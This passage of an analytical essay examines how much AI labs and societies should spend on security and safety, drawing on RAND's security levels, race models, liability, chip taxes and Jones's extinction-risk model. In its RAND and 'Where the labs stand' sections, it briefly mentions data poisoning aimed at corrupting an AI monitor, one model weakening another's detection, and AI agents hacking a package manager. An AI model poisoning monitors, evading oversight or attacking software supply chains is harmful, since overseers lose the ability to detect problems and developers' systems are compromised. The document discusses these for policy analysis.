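The evidence that bigger budgets buy better security is weak. In the 2019 survey of financial institutions, Deloitte found that those that spent more did not necessarily have more mature security programmes. In its older release, Gartner reported that organisations spent an average of 5.6% of their IT budget on security, with a range from 1% to 13%, and warned that the share could be misleading because secure organisations sometimes spend less than average.

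Philippou and colleagues asked respondents what they had gained from their spending. The most common answer was better compliance (45%), followed by stronger risk management (41%) and faster or more accurate detection of incidents (35%). These figures reflect respondents' own judgements, not counts of breaches. In the same survey, 30% of organisations had not tested or assessed their security in the past year, and 28% took more than three months to fix critical vulnerabilities. So an organisation can spend a normal share of its IT budget on security and still leave known vulnerabilities unfixed for months.

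Even good data on breaches would be hard to interpret, because firms that face more danger have reason to spend more on security. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a lab with an expected loss of $1 billion spent $216 million and still faced an expected loss of $316 million. A second firm with the same options for protection but an expected loss of only $400 million should spend $100 million, which would leave it with an expected loss of $200 million. Both budgets are optimal, but the lab spends more than twice as much and can still expect larger losses. Someone who compared the two without knowing their initial risk might conclude that security spending causes breaches.

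A fairer test would compare similar firms after a new rule forced only some of them to spend more. Without such evidence, a firm can use the average budget to judge whether its spending is unusual, but not whether it is too low.

### Applying the average to an AI lab

In most companies, IT supports the business. A frontier lab sells the output of its computers, so it is unclear what its "IT budget" should include.

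The hypothetical lab from earlier has 5,000 employees and spends $50 billion a year, including $40 billion on compute. Its office IT includes laptops, email and staff accounts. The financial institutions spent $2,700 per employee on security, or 10.9% of their IT budgets, which implies about $25,000 of IT spending per employee. At that rate, the lab would spend $124 million on office IT. The table applies the IANS averages to office IT spending, to all compute and to revenue, assuming the lab's revenue equals its spending.

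| What the share applies to | Size | Typical share | Security budget | Part of total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office IT | $124 million | 10.9% | $13.5 million | 0.03% |
| Revenue | $50 billion | 0.69% | $345 million | 0.7% |
| All compute | $40 billion | 10.9% | $4.4 billion | 8.7% |

The highest estimate is more than 300 times the lowest, so the choice of base matters far more than whether the typical share is 6% or 11%.

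Office IT spending is too narrow a base for setting an AI lab's security budget. An intruder who takes over a researcher's account may be able to reach the model weights, which are worth far more than the researcher's laptop. A bank's security budget per employee isn't designed to protect a single set of files that cost billions of dollars to produce.

All compute is probably too broad a base for the 10.9%. If the lab doubles the chips that serve customers, it has more machines to protect but not twice as many secrets. It also rents most of its chips, and the rent presumably covers guards, locks and much of the network security at the cloud company's data centres. Applying the full 10.9% to that rent would count some of this protection twice.

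The earlier example shows roughly how much choosing the wrong budget could cost. With no extra security, that lab had a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. Spending $13.5 million on security lowers the breach probability only to 8.8%, and spending and expected loss together come to $895 million. Spending $4.4 billion, the compute figure, lowers the probability to 0.2%, but the total is then about $4.4 billion, more than four times the expected loss with no extra security. The revenue figure is close to the best budget of $216 million, but only by coincidence. When everything in the example was 20 times as large, the best budget was $4.3 billion, which is close to the compute figure instead.

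The attackers also differ. When ENISA asked organisations what worried them most, 55% named ransomware, 47% attacks through suppliers and 35% phishing. Criminals are behind much of this, and they usually move on if a target is too difficult. An AI lab also has to consider foreign intelligence services that want its weights in particular.

### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND tried to define what protection against each kind of attacker would involve. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels, each meant to stop most attacks of a given scale.

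| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
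| 5 | The most capable states, pursuing a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A budget based on office IT would give the lab $13.5 million a year to defend against an attacker who, at level 5, might spend $1 billion on a single operation. The lab doesn't need to match that sum, since defence can be cheaper than attack. But the levels are a better starting point than an industry average, because the lab can first decide which attackers it has to stop and then estimate the cost of stopping them.

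RAND does not estimate the cost of reaching each level, and nobody could price the full list of measures for level 5 because some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. For example, RAND recommends developing a version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds secret keys, for machine learning. A lab could then use the weights inside the device without anyone being able to copy them out.

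Other measures are possible today but slow to put in place. Level 5 calls for strong limits on where software comes from, such as accepting only programs written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier. AI researchers use a huge amount of outside software, some of which volunteers maintain in their spare time. A lab that rewrote it all would have to hire many more engineers, any of whom could plant a flaw. Its new tools would also have far fewer users to find bugs than the popular ones they replaced. More money would help, but testing the new tools well would still take time.

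The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much security is enough. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. In terms of the Gordon–Loeb model, the first group expects a moderate budget to remove nearly all the risk, while the second expects even an enormous budget to remove little of the risk from states. This disagreement affects the right budget more than any difference between industry averages does.

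Even a lab that reached level 5 against theft might remain vulnerable to sabotage. Model weights can be terabytes in size, so a lab can make them hard to steal by tightly limiting how much data leaves its network. It can't limit incoming data nearly as much, because training requires large amounts of it. An attacker could hide harmful examples in that data, perhaps to corrupt the AI monitor that checks other models' behaviour. Monitors can also fail without an outside attacker. Hinton mentions a retrospective test involving Anthropic's monitoring in which one model's explanation weakened another AI system's ability to detect a problem.

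### Where the labs stand

Infosecurity Magazine reported on 10 September 2026 that Anthropic had revealed "yet another" cybersecurity incident. Such an incident can be anything from a leaked customer list to a stolen model. Repeated incidents are a reason to doubt a lab's everyday security, but they don't show that an outsider could take its weights, which the lab may protect much better than its other files.

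Four days later the magazine reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked RubyGems, a package manager that programmers use to get other people's code. Labs also depend on outside software, so a similar attack on a package they use could let an intruder into their systems.

The RubyGems attack also suggests that RAND's table may be going out of date. RAND measured attackers partly by the number of people and the amount of time they have, and a small team with capable AI agents can now attempt work that used to take a much larger team. If the table is going out of date, a lab has to spend more each year to stay at the same security level, unless AI lowers the cost of its defences just as quickly.

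### The cost in slower research

Strict security slows research, which may cost a lab more than anything in its security budget. Researchers have to wait for approval before they run certain experiments or install a new tool. Fewer of them can use the newest model, and they may not be able to take large amounts of data out of the secure network, in case it reveals something about the weights. Teams share fewer results with each other. As AI takes over more of the research, limits on how staff can use the strongest models will slow it more.

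Suppose these rules slow the invented lab's research by 10%. The lab spends $30 billion a year on R&D, so it would lose about $3 billion worth of work a year, nearly 14 times the $216 million it should spend on security in the earlier example. That spending left the lab $468 million better off. If the lab had to isolate its network to get that benefit, isolation would be worthwhile only if it slowed research by less than about 1.6%.

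That calculation counts only the lab's own losses. A government that worries about stolen models, or that would like AI progress to slow down anyway, could reasonably accept a much larger delay.

Strict security may slow safety research even more than capability research. Much of the safety work at AI companies involves testing the most capable model available, for example by trying to get it to evade a monitor, and this works best when many people can run many kinds of experiment. If security rules cut safety teams' output by 20%, the hypothetical lab's $1.5 billion of safety compute would produce what $1.2 billion did before, but the lab would still report that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety.

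## Harm to others, limited liability and competition

Strict security slows a lab's own research, but much of the benefit goes to other people. A thief can use a stolen model against anyone, and an accident with a powerful model could do damage far beyond the company that built it. A lab that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to spend too little on safety and security, even if it estimates everything correctly. Limited liability makes the shortfall bigger, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Competition can do the same if being more careful makes a lab fall behind its rivals.

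### Losses that fall on outsiders

In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added outsiders' losses to the Gordon–Loeb model. If a breach costs the firm *P* and outsiders *E*, the best security spending for society, *z*, minimises *z + S(z, v)(P + E)*, the spending plus the expected loss from a breach. They conclude that counting outside losses raises the best budget by at most 37% of the expected outside loss.

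This holds for the ceiling, which is 37% of expected loss, so adding $1 billion of expected loss to outsiders raises it by $370 million. The best budget can rise by more. In an earlier example, a lab with an expected loss of $1 billion had reason to spend nothing, because halving the breach probability would have cost it $1 billion. If outsiders also have an expected loss of $1 billion, the lab should spend $414 million, or 41% of the outside loss. That is 21% of the combined loss, still well below the ceiling.

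Losses to outsiders affect the budget less when protection is cheap. If $100 million halves the breach probability, the same lab should spend $216 million if it counts only its own losses. Adding an expected loss of $4 billion to outsiders makes the total loss five times the lab's own, but the lab should then spend $607 million, less than three times as much.

The US president's Council of Economic Advisers called the result "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). A firm that underinvests for this reason hasn't made a mistake, so better information about its own risks won't lead it to invest more.

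A lab's security can also depend on what other companies do. Suppose two labs share contractors and code, so an intruder who breaks into one has a 50% chance of getting into the other. An unprotected lab has a 40% chance of a direct break-in, and a breach by either route costs it $10 billion. Protection stops direct break-ins, but not intruders who come through the other lab. The table shows one lab's expected loss, before the cost of protection.

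| | Other lab unprotected | Other lab protected |
|---|---|---|
| Stays unprotected | $5.2 billion | $4 billion |
| Protects itself | $2 billion | nothing |

Protection is worth $3.2 billion to a lab if the other lab is unprotected and $4 billion if the other is protected. At a price of $3.5 billion, each lab should buy it only if it expects the other to do so. At $4.2 billion, neither should buy it, although both would be better off if both did, because each would pay $4.2 billion instead of facing an expected loss of $5.2 billion.

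Economists call this interdependent security. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) studied it in large computer networks where infections spread, and found that the users' own choices are always inefficient for the network as a whole. Sometimes protection becomes more attractive as others adopt it, as in the table, and everyone may wait for everyone else. Protection can also become less attractive as others adopt it. If it blocked both routes, it would be worth $5.2 billion next to an unprotected lab and only $4 billion next to a protected one, so at a price of $4.5 billion one lab would buy it and the other would free-ride.

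Security spending can also push thieves towards other labs. A government that would settle for any frontier model will probably target the least protected of several similar ones. A lab that becomes slightly harder to rob than its rivals may then be safer without making theft less likely overall, in which case part of its spending is wasted from society's point of view.

### A company can lose only what it is worth

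If the 1-in-1,000 chance of the earlier $10 trillion catastrophe applies every year, society's expected loss is $10 billion a year. A lab worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. The Gordon–Loeb ceilings are then about $3.7 billion a year for society and $0.37 billion a year for the lab.

The best budgets differ less than the ceilings do. If the first $100 million halves the probability of a breach, under the same breach function as before, the lab should spend $216 million to minimize its own costs or $900 million to minimize society's. Society's expected loss is $3.2 billion a year with the smaller budget and $1 billion with the larger one. These figures assume that society is risk-neutral. If it is risk-averse, it should spend more.

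Limited liability also affects what a lab spends its money on. An emergency plan that cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would save society $5 billion a year in expectation but save the lab nothing, because the lab would lose everything either way. The lab therefore has reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but no financial reason to make it smaller unless the harm could fall below what the company is worth.

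The problem is worse for smaller companies. A start-up worth $10 billion has an expected loss of only $10 million from the same catastrophe. A lab of any size also has a smaller expected loss if courts might fail to trace the harm to it.

### Racing to be first

In the examples so far, the lab can take as much time as it likes. Race models add a rival who might finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, set out a simple one:

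1. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI.
4. That AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds.

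Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, it is easy to find. Suppose every team chooses *s* and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and that win is now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when

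*s = μ/(en)*

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

A planner who could choose for every team would pick complete safety. In this model, the only drawback of precautions is that they set a team back in the race, so if all teams take full precautions, the most capable one still wins and there is no disaster.

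With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. But when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. If skill also matters enough, adding teams lowers the danger by making a weak winner less likely.

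Knowing each other's capabilities makes things worse here because the teams can see how close the race is. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and almost none when it is barely ahead.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a dial rather than something a lab pays for. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each player buy compute at a price *r* and divide it between performance, *X_p*, and safety, *X_s*. These produce

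*p = B·X_p^β* and *s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)*

where *p* is the performance of the player's AI and *s* is the odds that the player doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the player's research is, and α and β how well safety and performance scale with compute. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. (It is unrelated to the θ in the security models.)

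All players choose at the same time. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and each player loses *d* if somebody does. In the main version, any player can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

The equilibrium has no simple general formula, so Jensen and colleagues compute it numerically. But when there are two identical players, θ is zero and α equals β, each player buys (2 + 4*d*)ρ units of safety compute for every unit of performance compute, where ρ is the player's own chance of causing a disaster. If ρ is 10% and the players lose only the prize in a disaster, each buys 0.2 units of safety compute per unit of performance compute, which is 17% of its total. If each player also suffers a loss equal to the value of the prize, this rises to 0.6 units, or 38%. A planner who wanted the highest combined payoff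 would spend almost nothing on performance, because the prize is fixed and extra performance only changes who gets it. This is a weakness of the model, since better AI is useful in itself.

Jensen and colleagues also find that helping one player affects safety by changing the gap between the two. If θ is high, it is safer to subsidise the more productive player, who can then take more care. If θ is low, both players invest in safety anyway, and it can be better to help the weaker one so that it doesn't have to skimp on safety to keep up. A close race is therefore dangerous mainly when safety and performance conflict.

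*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies what happens as more firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the paper, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI is catastrophic but delays it. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

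When the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing to build AGI even though building it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race. Suppose safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the lab that builds it, a catastrophe costs each of two labs $200 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The lab that builds AGI expects to lose $20 billion. But a lab that drops out expects to lose $80 billion, because its rival carries on, while a lab that stays in with an even chance of winning expects to lose $50 billion. Staying in is better for the lab even if leaving would lower the risk to 30%, because it would still expect to lose $60 billion by leaving.

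If one firm in this position credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, the others should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

### Rivals who can watch each other

A promise is credible only if rivals would notice when a lab broke it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

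Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without such an agreement. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms choose only their speed in this model, not how much to spend on safety.

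Suppose both firms start level with each other and with safety. Each can pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, or race. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth more than permanent pacing, and pacing breaks down. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard is above this second cutoff, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that never does, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

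The table shows this for one invented case, with α = 0.6, β = 0.4, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 25% a year and the same hazard at any distance beyond safety. The cutoffs are 10% and 30% a year. The lead is in months of development at full speed.

| Hazard per year | From a level start | Largest lead at which the leader slows down for its rival | Longest delay in spotting a rival's progress that pacing survives |
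|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Both race | – | – |
| 12% | Racing or pacing | 4 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Racing or pacing | 21 months | 3.6 years |
| 35% | Pacing | Any | Any |

In this case, two profit-seeking firms that are level with each other would keep racing at a 5% yearly risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. A planner who also counted everyone else's losses would slow down at a much lower risk.

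A close rival makes pacing easier here, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, it leads to fewer precautions. A firm that is far ahead has to let its rival catch up before both settle into the same pace, and a large lead is worth too much to give up. Firms that are level have no lead to give up, but they need some way to respond to each other. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't respond because they choose only once.

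The same difference explains why information helps in one model and hurts in the other. If a firm can see that its rival has sped up, it can speed up too, which discourages the rival from speeding up first. The longer a lab can hide its internal models, the larger the lead it can build before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay before others react.

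Better monitoring doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good, where development itself creates the danger. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. Faster news makes stopping more worthwhile, but it also reduces the loss from waiting until the other firm has stopped. When firms are only moderately confident that their rivals are rational, a small increase in transparency can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and a larger increase can restore it.

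One of that paper's examples also shows how much competition can matter. If each firm gets half the market regardless of who is ahead, both stop after about 1.0 units of development time. If market shares depend moderately on who is ahead, the firm that goes furthest stops after 1.9 to 3.5 units, even though each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

### Pressures to spend more

Labs also have selfish reasons to spend on safety that the race models mostly leave out, such as the damage a bad incident can do to their reputation. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how investors react to cyberattacks, including a study in which attacks reduced a firm's market value by 3.6% over the following month. For a lab worth $1 trillion, that would be $36 billion. With a 5% chance of such an attack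 each year, the expected annual loss would be $1.8 billion, more than the $1 billion the same lab expected to lose from a catastrophe.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. Another study in the review found significant falls in share price only when intruders had reached confidential data, and a third found that investors reacted less strongly after 2001. A fourth put the typical cost of an incident at only about $200,000. Reputation also depends on what becomes public, and managers tend to keep attacks quiet unless investors already suspect one. So a lab worried about its share price has good reason to prevent embarrassing incidents, but less reason to spend on dangers outsiders would not notice.

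Customers want reliable products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe. In their model θ is then low or even negative, and companies can compete on performance without neglecting safety. Customer demand probably works well for faults that customers see every day, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files. It works less well for a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe, because customers can't tell which lab has made it less likely and most of the harm would fall on other people.

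A lab may also spend more on safety if it fears that a visible accident would bring stricter rules. Labs may even want rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita argues that such limits can benefit firms by reducing the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes a more general argument. It treats a lab as giving up some usefulness in exchange for safety. Better safety techniques provide more safety for the same sacrifice, and a bigger safety budget means the lab is willing to sacrifice more. If extra capability brings diminishing returns, a more capable developer will give up more usefulness for safety, because it loses less by slowing down. For example, a lab that is a year ahead of its rivals can take three months for extra testing more easily than one that is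 a month ahead.

On this argument, work that makes a careful lab more competitive could increase its safety budget. Redwood warns that the effect is weaker than it looks because advances leak to other companies, for example when staff change jobs. In a race model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. So Redwood's argument is most convincing for a lab with a clear lead and few competitors, and it holds only if that lab cares about the risk.

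Redwood also says its model stops working when a lab acts under pressure from regulators, the public or its staff. Such a lab will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may not be what reduces risk the most. This pressure can therefore increase what a lab calls its safety budget without making its models much safer.

### Liability, insurance and a tax on chips

Liability makes a lab pay for the harm it does to others, so it deals directly with externalities. In the earlier example of a $200 billion accident, full liability would raise the lab's best budget from about $0.5 billion to $2.8 billion, the best budget for society. This works only if the lab can pay. A $1 trillion lab can't cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, so full legal liability would still leave it with an expected loss of $1 billion.

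Compulsory insurance could go further, because the insurer would pay for damage the lab couldn't cover. A fair premium for full cover of the $10 trillion catastrophe would start at $10 billion a year. If spending $900 million on safety cut the probability by nine tenths, and the premium fell with it to $1 billion, the lab would save $9 billion a year in premiums and so have a strong reason to spend that much. It wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because the $10 billion premium is ten times its own expected loss.

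No insurer could pay $10 trillion, though. A law could require a smaller amount of cover, such as $100 billion, but a lab worth $1 trillion can already pay for harm of that size. Insurance would then add at most an outside inspector, and it would weaken the lab's reasons to be careful if the premium didn't depend on safety. The same requirement would matter much more for a start-up worth $10 billion, which couldn't pay for that harm itself. The premium would also be hard to set, because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe.

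A tax on AI chips doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm or prove who caused it, but it raises the price of safety compute as well as other compute. For the invented lab with $25 billion of R&D compute, a 10% tax would cost $2.5 billion, including $150 million on its safety work. Whether safety improves depends on how labs respond. In Jensen and colleagues' model with identical players, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

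Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and both players double all their compute. The odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 2, the odds fall by 29%, because the added performance raises the risk more than the added safety lowers it, and a tax that reverses the doubling helps. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%, and the tax does harm. Jensen and colleagues tested this rule numerically at many parameter values but did not give a general proof. They also mention evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow, which would count against a tax. But harmless answers from a chatbot are a poor guide to whether a much more powerful system would stay under control.

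Taxes also work poorly when developers disagree about the danger, according to a 2023 finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that Gan cites. A single rate may be too low to restrain a developer who thinks the risk is trivial, and higher than necessary for one who is already careful. Exempting safety compute from the tax would help, but would give labs a reason to relabel capability research as safety.

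The use of the tax revenue may matter more than the higher price. A 10% tax on the invented lab's $40 billion of compute would raise $4 billion if the lab bought as much as before, compared with the $1.5 billion of compute it gives to safety. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Such a tax, or a legal minimum share for safety, would raise safety spending without waiting for each lab to choose it.

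Subsidies are another way to change the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single player can make disaster as unlikely as one wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it does not need to rush. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A smaller subsidy can backfire, even when it goes to a somewhat more safety-conscious player, because the rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a case for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, or for a cautious public project that encourages private firms to slow down.

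A country that adopts any of these measures, such as a chip tax or strict liability, may slow its own labs relative to foreign ones. Jensen and colleagues point out that governments may therefore regulate too little, just as labs may spend too little on safety.

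## How much a whole society should spend: the Jones model

A government that uses a chip tax or any other measure to make labs spend more on safety has to decide how much they should spend. The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated an amount for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He counts the loss of everyone's life instead of a company's losses, and his main estimates come to several percent of national income a year.

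### The Covid comparison

Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity to limit that risk. In a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from Covid was, a similar sacrifice could make sense.

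The comparison is loose, as Jones admits. The pandemic was short, and the same sacrifice spread over ten years would be only 0.4% of GDP a year. There is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home also mostly protected themselves, as Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, but nobody can buy personal protection from extinction.

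Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life, the roughly $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to prevent one expected death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is at least 5% of GDP a year. But this is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, which no available spending would do. To set a budget, Jones also needs to know how much risk the money would remove.

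### Consumption now or survival later

In the model, a typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption, *c*, and spending on AI safety, *x*. After *T* years there is a single moment of danger. Humanity dies out with probability *δ(x)*, which falls as spending rises, and otherwise people go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV*

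where *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consuming *c* and *β* discounts the future. The best choice is where a dollar of safety spending does as much good as a dollar of consumption:

*u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV*

This is the same stopping rule as in the firm's problem, with satisfaction in place of money. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, multiplying both sides by *x* and rearranging gives

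*s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the discounted value of a person's remaining years, divided by a year's consumption. Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

For a quick check, Jones uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so *s* is also about 1.8% of GDP. He considers these figures cautious, but the 0.01 is not based on data.

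For more exact results, Jones assumes a formula for the risk:

*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

The first part is risk that spending cannot remove. The second part shrinks exponentially as spending rises, like the invented lab's accident risk. Since *α = −T ln(1 − ξ)*, α depends on how effectively spending reduces risk and how many years there are to spend.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
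|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of that removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| *V* | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| *T* | Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |

Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. In the model, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter. Someone who is 40 today will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the 180 to 135, and discounting lowers it to about 120.

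### What the model gives

With the baseline values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. It removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
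| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

As with the invented lab, the best budget is smaller when spending is either ineffective or very effective. Every figure in the table is above 5%. The baseline effectiveness of spending is 0.275, far above the 0.01 in the quick check, which is why the best budget is 15.8% rather than 1.8%.

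Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each parameter at random from its range. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, and they aren't the odds that a given policy is right. A society has to pick one budget before it knows how dangerous AI is or how much the spending would reduce the danger, and the best single budget may differ from the average of the budgets that would be best in each case.

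The runs that gave zero follow from a simple condition. Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar does less good than consuming it, which happens when

*αφδ₀ × βV/u′(y) < 1*

For small values of ξ, α is about *ξT*. The rest of the left-hand side is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk. At the baseline, that is 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 years of income, so Jones's approximate rule is to spend nothing if *ξT* × 0.6 is below 1. The baseline value is 3, or 4.2 with the exact α. If only one parameter changes from the baseline, spending falls to zero when the initial risk is below about 0.24%, when money can remove less than about 12% of the risk, or when spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable part.

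The main results haven't changed since Jones first circulated them. He called spending 1.8% "likely optimal" in his January 2025 draft and softened this to "could be optimal" by March. The abstract of the published chapter has the same figures but now says the danger may come over "the next decade or two". The book's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, put the chapter's baseline at around 16% in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*.

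### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

Adding up the costs reveals a problem with the baseline result. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years takes 1.58 years of income. The model treats income and consumption as equal, so at $56,000 a year this comes to about $88,000 per person. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. On these figures, the programme costs more than twice what it is worth.

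The mismatch seems to come from the units. The formula for α counts *T* years of effect from the spending, but the value of life is in single years of consumption, so the model compares the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. If each period lasts ten years, a life should be worth 18 periods of consumption, not 180. The quick check has the same problem. With ten years of spending, it should give about 0.18% of GDP a year, or roughly $56 billion.

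Dividing the value of life by *T* also changes the condition for spending nothing, which becomes approximately ξ × 0.6 < 1. With Jones's baseline parameters, the left side falls from 3 to 0.3, or from 4.2 to 0.42 without the approximation. Both new values are below 1, so the best budget is zero.

With a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller, so Jones's results still hold for risks ten times larger:

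| Initial extinction risk | Best spending as Jones reports it | Best spending with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |

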